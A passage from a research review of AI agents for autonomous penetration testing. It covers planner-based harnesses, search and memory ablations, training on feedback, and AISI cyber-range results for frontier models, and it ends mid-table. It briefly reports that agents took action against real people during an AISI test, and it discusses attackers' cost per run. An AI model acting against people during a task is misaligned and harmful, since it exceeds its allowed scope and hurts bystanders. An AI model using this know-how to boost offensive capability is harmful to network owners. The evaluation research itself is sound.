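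In one run described earlier, an agent continued as if it had privileged access after its validator marked the credential tasks as incomplete. A classical planner would have stopped the agent because the planner's state would not have included that access. However, the planner checks actions only against recorded facts, so if a misconfigured scan misses the flaw in the web server, the planner will reject a break-in that would have worked.

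Another difficulty is that someone has to describe the actions. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that traditional attack planners need people to prepare the exploits in advance, while agents based on language models can search for exploits themselves. One earlier planner for privilege escalation covered only about 30 actions. Wang, Li and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to build a much larger library for their system, Aurora. The model read the documentation of five attack tools and assigned the actions preconditions and effects from a fixed vocabulary. The library contains 5,555 actions, excluding those that didn't fit the vocabulary.

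Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 actions by hand. The model had the preconditions exactly right for 93% of them and the effects for 86%. A wrong effect can make any plan that relies on it fail. In one published attack plan, for example, the step labelled as raising privileges only copies a store of protected credentials. The attacker gains no privileges until they recover a usable credential and log in with it, so a planner that took the label as the step's effect would go on to choose actions that need administrator privileges the attacker doesn't yet have.

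Aurora produces realistic attacks for testing detection systems, and its planner receives the target's software, known flaws and network layout in advance. Wang, Li and colleagues don't attempt to plan with incomplete information, and they name obstacles to using their approach in a penetration test, where the agent doesn't know the network. The planner would lack facts about the environment, the effects of its actions would be uncertain, and its vocabulary might have no predicate for something important. The system would also have to translate each observation into the planner's format.

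### Classical planning when the target is unknown

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, built CheckMate, the system mentioned earlier, to address these obstacles. In CheckMate, the effect of an action can stay open until the action has run. The system works in a loop:

1. The planner checks whether it can reach the goal from the known facts. If it can, the system carries out the plan.
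2. If it can't, the planner lists the actions that are possible now, and a language model picks one.
3. An agent runs the action, using a template that fixes the tool and the structure of the command.
4. A parser or a language model converts the output into new facts, and the loop starts again.

In CheckMate, the software works out which steps are possible and the model carries them out. This is nearly the reverse of Incalmo's design, in which the model orders the steps and fixed software carries them out.

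The researchers tested CheckMate on 120 vulnerable applications, chosen at random from the public Vulhub collection and stripped of identifying names. It obtained an interactive shell with ordinary user rights on 88% of them. The strongest existing system in their tests was Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. On 20 tasks both systems could solve, CheckMate cost an average of $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes, 53% cheaper and 54% faster than Claude Code with the same model. When the researchers ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded in all three attempts on 75% of the tasks.

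One target, an old version of the messaging software ActiveMQ, shows where some of the savings came from. CheckMate scanned every port, confirmed the software version and ran a matching exploit in three steps, while Claude Code took 26. Claude Code's first scans failed because it ran them without the administrator rights they needed, and it switched to slower methods instead of fixing the scans. It then scanned the first 100 ports, the first 1,000 and a list of common ones before finding the right one. Later, it interrupted its check of the software version to try default passwords. The step counts somewhat exaggerate the difference because one of CheckMate's predefined actions can do the work of several ordinary commands, so cost and time are fairer comparisons.

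CheckMate's gains could come from its planner or from its prepared commands. Wang, Shi and colleagues gave Claude Code a searchable database describing more than 14,000 attack modules, scripts and scanning templates. In another version, they made it maintain a structured planning file. CheckMate was still the cheapest and fastest in these tests, so neither access to tool descriptions nor writing an unenforced plan explains its whole advantage. The researchers didn't test the prepared commands without the planner, so they can't say how much each contributed.

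The test also favoured short attacks. Each target simulated a flaw in a single application, with little or no opportunity for lateral movement, so the long chains of dependencies that should benefit most from a classical planner were largely missing. CheckMate's published loop also adds facts but never removes them, so on a larger network the planner might keep relying on a connection that had dropped or a password that had changed.

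### How much planning is left to the model

Critics can object that designers have moved the expertise into the tools, so success is weaker evidence of the model's own ability to plan. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 3.5 with and without Incalmo supports this objection. In the Equifax-inspired network, the toolkit identified and exploited the flaw within a single task, and the model needed no specialist knowledge. Anthropic's summary of the early Incalmo results also acknowledges that the developers built some of the tools with these test scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new tools for real networks.

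The list of tasks also provides strategic guidance. Sonnet 3.5 never scanned the target network when it had only a shell, but Incalmo offered scanning as one of five options that together outline a typical attack. Anthropic suggests that the model already had the strategic reasoning and lacked technical knowledge and problem-solving ability, but the list may have supplied some of the strategy too. The small differences between models also suggest this, because the larger models should have had a clearer lead if choosing among the five tasks still required difficult planning.

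The usual reply is that human teams also rely on tools. Singer and colleagues modelled Incalmo on expert red teams, which think in terms of attack stages and use established software for each one. This reply is good for assessing what an attacker could achieve, because attackers can use such tools too and Incalmo's code is public, but it is weaker for assessing how well the model plans.

However, Caldera, which has a library of more than 1,000 actions but no language model, didn't obtain a target in any of the ten networks in the audit. The model must have contributed something, unless Caldera's library lacked the right actions. A better test would keep Incalmo's executors and replace the model with a simple rule that scans every network, attacks every machine found, searches each one and copies whatever it finds. The ablations in *Incalmo* don't include this comparison.

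Human testers can also work around a tool that fails. Anthropic describes a simulation from summer 2025 in which a prepared tool for getting past a Windows security feature stopped working, and Sonnet 4 used a different known method. An agent restricted to Incalmo's five tasks could do this only if the executor already included an alternative. A harness that offers both high-level actions and shell access would keep this flexibility but might bring back some of the waste.

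Newer models can do more without the high-level tasks. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a shell and standard penetration-testing tools, then ran it for 60 minutes on each of eight undefended networks from the Incalmo project's benchmark. It captured 67 of 164 flags, the hidden strings that marked its targets. It captured every flag in four small and medium networks but none in two others. On the 30-machine Enterprise A network, it captured 20 of 30 flags but never found the service that led to the ten databases. Singer and colleagues had made the data in those databases the goal of that network, so the run would have failed completely by their measure.

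## Experiments that change how an agent searches and remembers

An agent with a better list of actions must still decide how long to keep trying one of them. After three failed logins, a fourth might work, or scanning another server might be better. In search theory, this is a choice between exploring (gathering information about other options) and committing to the option that looks best so far. The earlier audit of 200 failed runs found some agents that explored too much and others that explored too little.

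Human testers make this choice by considering how many attempts have failed and how good their evidence is. PentestGPT v2, a new system from the researchers who did that audit, is meant to give agents similar judgement.

### A difficulty index

PentestGPT v2 keeps a tree of possible attacks and gives each branch a Task Difficulty Index:

$$\mathrm{TDI}=0.3H+0.3(1-E)+0.2C+0.2(1-S)$$

All four inputs lie between 0 and 1.

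- $H$ is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, rescaled so that the shortest active branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
- $E$ is the average strength of the evidence along the branch. A working password counts as 1.0, a confirmed flaw with a known exploit as 0.8, a software version that matches a known flaw as 0.5 and a guess as 0.3.
- $C$ is the share of the context window in use.
- $S$ is the success rate on the branch so far, smoothed so that an untried branch starts at 0.5.

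The agent attacks if the index is below 0.3 and gathers more information if it is above 0.6. In between, the language model receives the scores and chooses the next step.

Suppose branch A leads to a confirmed flaw a few steps from the goal, with $H=0.2$, $E=0.8$, $C=0.3$ and $S=0.5$. Its index is $0.06+0.06+0.06+0.10=0.28$, so the agent commits to it. Branch B is based on a matching version number. It appears to need many steps and has failed three times, with $H=0.9$, $E=0.5$, $C=0.6$ and $S=0.2$. Its index is $0.27+0.15+0.12+0.16=0.70$, so the agent looks for better evidence before attacking again.

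The estimate of remaining steps is the weakest input. In a pilot study on 50 trajectories from the GOAD Windows network, GPT-4o's estimates were wrong by 4.2 steps on average, a large error when a successful attack on GOAD takes five to ten steps. But the model ranked the branches fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between its estimates and the true values, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The designers therefore rescaled the estimates instead of using them directly.

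Rescaling discards the absolute size of the estimates, so three branches with estimates of 3, 4 and 5 steps get the same values of $H$ as three with estimates of 30, 40 and 50. $H$ therefore helps identify the shortest branch but doesn't reveal when all of them are too long. Because the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6 are fixed, an agent with only bad options may still commit to the least bad one.

The exact weights matter little. On 30 trajectories, the agent completed 71.2% of subtasks with equal weights and 73.8% with the chosen weights. The researchers picked the weights using those same trajectories, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

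### Choosing and abandoning branches

The index also affects which branch the agent works on next. The harness picks the branch $n$ with the highest value of

$$\phi(n)+\sqrt{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_n}}-0.5\,\mathrm{TDI}(n)$$

where $\phi(n)$ is the branch's promise, an estimate of how likely it is to work. $N$ is the number of actions so far in the run and $N_n$ the number on that branch. The middle term is a bonus for branches the agent has hardly tried.

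Suppose the agent has taken 20 actions, including 10 on branch A, which has a promise of 0.9, and 3 on branch B, which has a promise of 0.4. Branch A scores $0.9+0.77-0.14=1.53$ and branch B scores $0.4+1.41-0.35=1.46$, so the agent stays with A. After a failure, the harness multiplies the branch's promise by 0.7 and adds 0.03. One more failure on A lowers its promise to 0.66 and its score to about 1.26, while B's score rises slightly to 1.47. The agent then switches to B and, because B's index is above 0.6, starts by gathering information.

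The agent prunes a branch whose index stays above 0.8 after three attempts, and considers it again only if it later finds credentials that might open it. In the tuning runs, a stricter rule (0.7 after two attempts) wrongly pruned 8.4% of branches, compared with 2.8% for the chosen rule. A looser rule (0.9 after three attempts) wrongly pruned 1.2% but spent 6.9 attempts on hopeless branches, compared with 4.1 for the chosen rule.

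The formula makes pruning depend partly on how full the context window is, not only on the branch's merits. The lowest evidence score is 0.3, so a branch with the longest horizon and no successes can score at most $0.3+0.21+0.2=0.71$ from the three terms that describe it. Its index can pass 0.8 only when more than 45% of the context window is in use, so the same branch could survive early in a run and be pruned later.

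Pruning also removes workable attacks that are unfamiliar to the model. PentestGPT v2 took over 12 of 13 practice machines but failed on PlayerTwo, which uses a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the right service, failed three times and pruned the branch. It can't tell from repeated failure and a long estimated horizon whether a path is impossible or needs an idea the model hasn't had yet.

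### Memory outside the context window

The designers included context use in the index because they had measured how accuracy falls as the context window fills. They wrote 50 short tasks, such as finding a password in a tool's output and trying to log in with it, and padded them with realistic scan results and session histories. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed above 90% accuracy until the window was 40% full. Accuracy then fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. Beyond 40%, 42% of the errors came from ignoring earlier information, 31% from inventing tool output, and 27% from running plausible but wrong commands.

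A context window 40% full holds about 51,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 400,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a single threshold may hide large differences between the models. These models are also old, and newer ones may tolerate fuller windows.

PentestGPT v2 stores facts in a database outside the context window to avoid filling it. The database has entries for machines, services, credentials, open sessions and flaws, each linked to the point in the tree where the agent found it. When the agent works on a branch, the harness loads the steps that led there, the facts about that target and short summaries of the other branches. The harness starts compressing less relevant text when the window is 40% full and removes older steps at 70%.

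### Results and ablations

PentestGPT v2 was tested with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It did best on the 104 XBOW web challenges with Opus 4.5 in extended reasoning mode, solving 91% in the best of three trials and 89% on average. It also took over 12 of the 13 practice machines and 4 of the 5 GOAD machines. The best results from older systems were 61% of the web challenges, 9 practice machines and 2 GOAD machines.

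They then started from a plain shell and added one part at a time, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

| Version | XBOW challenges | Practice machines, of 13 | GOAD machines, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty index and tree search added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer gives the model documented interfaces to 38 security tools and a searchable store of attack techniques. It helped most on the short web challenges and not at all on GOAD, where the next two parts each raised the total by one machine. This pattern fits the earlier finding that long attacks fail mostly because of poor planning, although the gains on GOAD are small.

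The researchers added the parts in a fixed order, so the table can't show how memory would have performed without the tree search or separate the effect of the difficulty index from that of the tree. In a partial test on the tuning runs, they stopped using the index to choose branches, and completion fell from 73.8% to 68.4%.

PentestGPT v2 changed direction much more often than the original PentestGPT. It explored 7.8 branches per machine, up from 3.2, and went 5.1 steps down a path before switching, down from 12.4. On Falafel, where the original had never stopped trying to crack passwords, repeated failures raised the index and led the new system to look for other ways past the login. It found one only after the tool layer retrieved documentation that explained the odd format of the administrator's hash.

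Stored knowledge doesn't always help an agent. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six penetration-testing frameworks, and three improved, one of them from 42 points to 57. The retrieved material often didn't match the target and led the agent to a wrong theory of the attack.

The extra searching made long attacks more expensive. A typical GOAD run took 234 model calls, about three hours and $28.50. PentestGPT v2 made 18% more calls than the older systems on GOAD, but 23% fewer on the web challenges.

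The practice machines have public solutions, so a Hack The Box competition from May to August 2025 was a better test. It had 13 new machines with no solutions available yet. Using Opus 4.1, the system completed 10 of them and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two hardest.

### Did only the planning failures fall?

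PentestGPT v2 reportedly reduced planning failures from 58% to 27% while capability failures stayed unchanged. The 58% is a share of the 200 failed runs in the earlier audit, and capability failures made up the other 42%. If the 27% is also a share of failed runs, capability failures now make up the other 73%, so their share has risen.

If 42 capability failures remain for every 100 original failures and make up 73% of the new total, about 58 failures are left, and 16 of them are planning failures. Alternatively, 27 could be the number of planning failures left for every 100 original failures. Together with the 42 capability failures, that would leave 69. The percentages can't be shares of all runs, because 58% and 42% add up to 100%, which would mean that every run had failed.

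The claim that capability failures stayed unchanged is hard to believe, because neither workable reading of it fits the web results. With GPT-5.2, the original PentestGPT failed 47% of the XBOW challenges. If capability gaps caused 68% of those failures, as they did in the earlier audit of older models, they account for about 32% of all the challenges. PentestGPT v2 failed only 15% for any reason, so its capability failures would have fallen by more than half. The ablation also suggests that they fell, since the tool layer alone raised completion by 14 points. Planning failures probably fell as well.

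### Older systems become more alike

Stronger models have narrowed some differences between older systems. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst systems shrank from nine valid successes with GPT-4.1 to seven with GPT-5.1, but the gap in partial progress widened.

On XBOW, the five older systems in the earlier audit scored within 9 points of one another with GPT-5. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, four of them scored between 50% and 61%, and the same model with only a plain shell scored 54%. Most of the older harnesses therefore added little or nothing to what the newer model could do with a shell. PentestGPT v2 still scored 24 points higher than the best of them.

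*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports a less uniform pattern for another recent system, which looks for flaws in source code and tries to exploit them. Its lead over the best competing agent on Cybench fell from 27 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 with Gemini 3 Pro. On two other exploitation benchmarks, its lead stayed about the same.

### Taking away feedback and memory

Co-RedTeam also reports tests using Gemini 2.5 Pro in which parts of the system were removed one at a time. In CyberGym, the last benchmark in the table, agents try to reproduce known flaws in real software.

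| Version | Cybench | BountyBench (exploitation) | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 59.1% | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| No check of commands before they run | 52.3% | 42.5% | 28.3% |
| No memory of earlier tasks | 50.0% | 40.0% | 22.6% |
| No execution of commands | 17.5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |

Without execution, the system did little better on Cybench than the same model with no harness, which solved 13.6%. Almost all of the harness's benefit therefore depends on interacting with the target. But removing execution took away both the agent's ability to act and its observations, and some tasks can't be solved without acting. Letting the agent run commands but hiding the results would better isolate the effect of the observations.

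*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) counted duplicate commands under four kinds of memory as GPT-4o attacked a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. Success rates don't measure this repetition.

| What the agent could see | Duplicate commands | Successful runs, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| List of past commands, each marked success or failure | 16.67% | 5 |
| Full conversation history | 40.48% | 2 |
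| Summarised results only | 49.15% | 2 |
| Condensed summaries of the history | 68.75% | 1 |

The short list worked better than the full history, which contains the same commands among a lot of other text. Each kind of memory was tested in only five runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and longer failed runs may again have inflated the measured repetition.

In a larger test, the complete system succeeded in 59 of 70 runs, compared with 46 without the list. Li and colleagues also say that the list cut one stage of an attack from an average of 52 rounds to 3, but that comparison is unreliable because 52 exceeds their stated limit of 30 rounds per stage.

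The same system checks for invalid actions. Across the runs with parts of the system removed, 16 of the 53 attack modules that GPT-4o requested did not exist. A program replaced each invented name with the most similar real one, which recovered 10 of the 16. Removing this program cut successes from 59 to 50. This correction can prevent an obvious error, but the closest name may belong to a module that does something else.

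Better records may not be enough for smaller models. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied general agents that solve coding puzzles by calling tools. It counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a call and got the same result. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised older steps to save space. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less often with its full history, but summarising nearly tripled its rate.

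To find out why, the researchers deleted the record of the agent's latest call from 300 histories. Qwen3-8B then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. Yet in a quarter of whole runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. When the summaries explicitly listed past actions, 52.0% to 62.7% of runs still had loops, hardly better than with ordinary summaries.

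This seems to conflict with the result for APT-Agent, where a list of past commands helped a lot. GPT-4o is much larger than Qwen3-8B, and APT-Agent's list covered one short stage of an attack and marked every failure. Either difference could explain the different results. An attack agent with a strong model and a clear log of failures would better represent current systems, but no experiment has yet measured how often such an agent repeats itself over a long attack on a network.

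Another common remedy for repetition is reflection, in which the agent considers why an action failed. He, Dong and colleagues argue that agents often retry without diagnosing the failure, and they favour designs that first decide whether the tool or the strategy was at fault, though they infer this from systems that also differ in other ways. In the controlled test by Chen and colleagues, asking a stuck agent to reflect reduced the share of runs with loops only from 57.3% to 55.3%.

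### Training on feedback

Training can change how the model itself responds to an observation. In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. The model first learned to predict the next command in more than 500 expert walkthroughs, then trained on live capture-the-flag tasks. It earned 1 point for finding the hidden string and 0.1 for a command that ran successfully, and lost 0.1 for a malformed or failed command.

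On AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks, the share solved at least once in three attempts rose from 3.0% to 24.2%, a gain of seven tasks. With either stage alone, it reached 9.1%. On Cybench, the share rose from 7.5% to 15.0%, a gain of three tasks, and the model used 31% fewer tokens. These scores are low by current standards.

The reward discourages invalid commands but not irrelevant ones. Listing the same folder again earns 0.1 points if the command runs. An agent that finds the string on its second turn earns 1.1 points, while one that spends seven turns on valid but irrelevant commands and finds it on the eighth earns 1.7. The lower token use suggests the model didn't learn to delay much, but Kong and colleagues don't report how many of its commands were useful.

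*Mastermind* (2026) rewards progress more directly. It trains only the planner and leaves the model that carries out the plans unchanged. The reward is based on milestones in CyberGym tasks, so a plan that gets partway can receive credit, but just running a command is not enough.

Training may help agents partly by teaching good habits, which they can learn without feedback from a real computer. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used published solutions to old puzzles to have one language model play the attacker and another imitate the computer's responses. It kept only the runs that ended with the puzzle's correct answer. Training on 9,464 of these simulated runs raised Qwen3-32B's average score on three sets of real puzzles from 22.0% to 33.4%. The paper reports that the trained agents were better at reading noisy output and got stuck less. Because the computer's responses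 in the training data were invented, the model could not have learned these skills from a real target.

One of the clearest effects of training is that agents take fewer invalid actions. *CyberForge* (2026) trained models for security tasks in software repositories, using trajectories from stronger models. For one model, the number of tasks with badly formatted output fell from 38 to 2 or 0, depending on which stronger model it learned from. A smaller model still produced badly formatted output in 12.7% of tasks.

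Chen and colleagues trained models to avoid repeating themselves. Whenever an agent looped, they paired the repeated call with the first different action that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the new action. This required no correct answers or human judgement. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 4.7. But its success rate barely changed, rising from 25.1% to 25.9%, so most of the runs that had looped now failed in fewer steps. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, while its loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%. This may be because it more often had a useful alternative once it stopped repeating itself.

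## Long runs on simulated networks with frontier models

The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than the Qwen3 models that Chen and colleagues trained, and evaluators let them use far more tokens. One run in the Incalmo project's audit used 54,000 tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run on its cyber ranges, about 1,850 times as many.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

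AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete runs. Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, since the three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps.

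Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview did not complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI then received a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for that checkpoint and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had initially found that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs and never completed Cooling Tower, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

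| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference as large as 3 versus 6 would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because no model had completed that range before.

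The number of complete runs is also very sensitive to reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that finished 30% of its runs would get past each step about 96.3% of the time, counting retries, and an agent that finished 60% would do so about 98.4% of the time.

False successes probably didn't inflate these results. AISI manually checks the transcripts of its published capability evaluations for cheating, and to its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports.

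### How progress grows with tokens

AISI plots steps completed against tokens used. The news site The Decoder describes the chart for The Last Ones as showing GPT-4o's curve flattening early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply past a million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens.

The most detailed evidence on larger budgets comes from shorter tasks. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns. Both harnesses condensed older history so that a run could continue beyond the context window. AISI's success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget $B$:

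$$\text{success rate}\approx a+b\log_2 B$$

Each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount, $b$, to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Those budgets are about 4.6 doublings apart, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

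A low token limit can hide a good deal of a model's ability. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the same type of harness, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. Many earlier models stopped improving early in a run because they lost track of the situation, recovered poorly from failures and struggled to plan over long periods, so extra tokens mostly added cost.

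AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the comparison to seven benchmarks. The Decoder reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent and that newer models again benefited more. However, AISI notes that results from METR, a research non-profit, suggest weaker gains on some software engineering tasks.

Even the longest of these runs are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. The same number of tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download. A full penetration test by a human team costs thousands of dollars, but it covers more than one attack on one small network.

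At these prices, an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the cost of one Opus run, but the extra runs help only if they fail in different places. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled.

### What the extra tokens pay for

Some of the extra tokens go to necessary work. In AISI's seven-benchmark study, models used more tokens on tasks that would take a human expert longer. The remaining tokens may give an agent time to recognise a dead end, work out what went wrong and return to a better path, or the agent may just use them to try one variation after another, learning little from the failures.

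Trial and error can look a lot like skill. If each variation has a 5% chance of getting past an obstacle, 20 attempts succeed about 64% of the time and 40 attempts about 87%, even though the agent understands the obstacle no better than when it started.

The logarithmic curve is consistent with the agent spending its extra tokens either diagnosing its errors or guessing. If tasks vary widely in the number of tokens they need, each doubling of the limit lets the agent complete a few more in either case.

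The cost per success gives a little more information. Irregular proposed calculating it by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. For example, if ten runs cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. If the budget doubles to $20 per run and five succeed, it falls to $40. If the budget doubles again to $40 per run and only six succeed, it rises to about $67.

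AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise on difficult tasks. AISI explains the rise by suggesting that extra turns eventually only prolong runs in which the model has made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it can't solve. If so, even models that benefit from large budgets waste some of their later turns. But AISI based this explanation on theory rather than a count of dead ends in the transcripts, and the curve could also rise because the remaining tasks are harder.

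An experiment could separate the two readings more directly. When an agent gets stuck, researchers could save the state of the network and run two copies of the agent from that point, one with its full history and the other with only the access and passwords it had gained and no record of its failed attempts. If both copies got past the obstacle equally often with the same number of tokens, the agent had learned nothing useful from its failures. Comparing one long run with ten short ones would be less fair, because every short run would have to repeat the early steps.

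Researchers could also measure recovery in existing transcripts. They could count the actions an agent takes between an observation that contradicts its plan and a change of plan, and the new findings it makes per million tokens. They could also check whether later attempts test a new assumption or repeat a failed one in different words, the distinction Lohrasbi and colleagues asked their judges to make.

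AISI's posts on inference scaling and The Last Ones report steps, tokens and costs but none of these measures. The nearest evidence comes from much smaller experiments, such as Chen and colleagues' deleted-record test, which used an 8-billion-parameter model on coding puzzles.

The transcripts needed for a better answer exist. AISI already profiles what its agents do during runs, partly to find bugs that would distort the scores, and has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work. CyScenarioBench records dead-end plans and wrong choices at branches, but Irregular describes its tracking of errors over long runs as coarse and hasn't published error rates with the benchmark.

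### A network with no planted route

AISI arranged weaknesses in its earlier ranges to make an attack possible. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

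AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents took action against real people during a test, an incident it reported in August 2026. It resumed most evaluation work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). From 10 to 13 November, it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with internet access switched off.

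AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the publicly available versions. The times and costs in the table come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the run counts come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

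| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but the result is still far stronger than Mythos Preview's on The Last Ones or Cooling Tower. It depended on a large token budget. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of the runs before they finished. AISI cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or tokens, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) repeats this caveat.

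AISI also describes behaviour in the Astra models that it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Testing a hypothesis before acting on it is good grounding, and the agents in the trajectory audits often failed to do it. AISI's description is weaker evidence than a measurement would be, because it doesn't include how often the hypotheses were wrong or how long the models kept the wrong ones.

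A configuration mistake made the starting position easier than AISI intended. The models could reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login credentials. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. These conditions weaken the result as evidence about real companies, but they don't explain how the models found an attack that nobody had prepared for them.

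OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One way to meet OpenAI's threshold for that rating is to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI considers its own results consistent with the rating.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, but its typical run was much less efficient than its fastest, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median cost. The efficiency measure defined earlier divides the length of the shortest successful trajectory by the length of the agent's own. If cost replaced length and the fastest run were the reference, a typical run would score about 0.3. The typical run therefore did a lot of work that success did not strictly require, though that work was not necessarily wasted, since the fastest run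 may have made lucky guesses where others investigated sensibly.

The Incalmo project's rule for irrelevant commands would be hard to apply to Zero Energy, because AISI planted no route on which to base a reference solution. Researchers could use the models' own successful attacks as references, but these are likely to be incomplete for a network with several unplanned routes.

### Whether stronger models remove planning failures

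In 2025, Incalmo found that smaller models given high-level tasks outperformed larger models given a shell, which suggested that the harness mattered more than the model. In early 2026, PentestGPT v2 argued for difficulty-aware search because stronger models alone would not fix planning failures.

The range results contradict the strong form of that claim. With the same token limit, Mythos Preview got six steps further than Opus 4.6 on average, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier version had failed to complete. In AISI's scaling study, newer models made better use of large budgets even when the type of harness stayed the same. AISI can't say exactly how much the harness contributed, but model improvements clearly helped agents get further through a long chain of dependent steps.

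The Incalmo project stopped its trials after 75 minutes, and its agents might have recovered from some of their errors with more time. But older models gained little from extra tokens, so the recent progress seems to need both a large budget of time and tokens and a model that can use it.

The weaker claim that planning remains the harder part even for strong models still held well into 2026. AISI's six longest single tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt without that limit. Yet with 100 million tokens it completed only 3 of 10 runs of The Last Ones, where the average step would take an expert less than 40 minutes. This suggests that skill at individual tasks was not the only obstacle.

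However, an average can hide one very hard step. AISI warns in its comparison of open-weight models that progress curves can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The audits of failed runs used the trajectories to try to determine the cause, but their judgments of borderline cases differed even on much shorter attacks.

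Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar gap between single tasks and long scenarios, and found that it had narrowed.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
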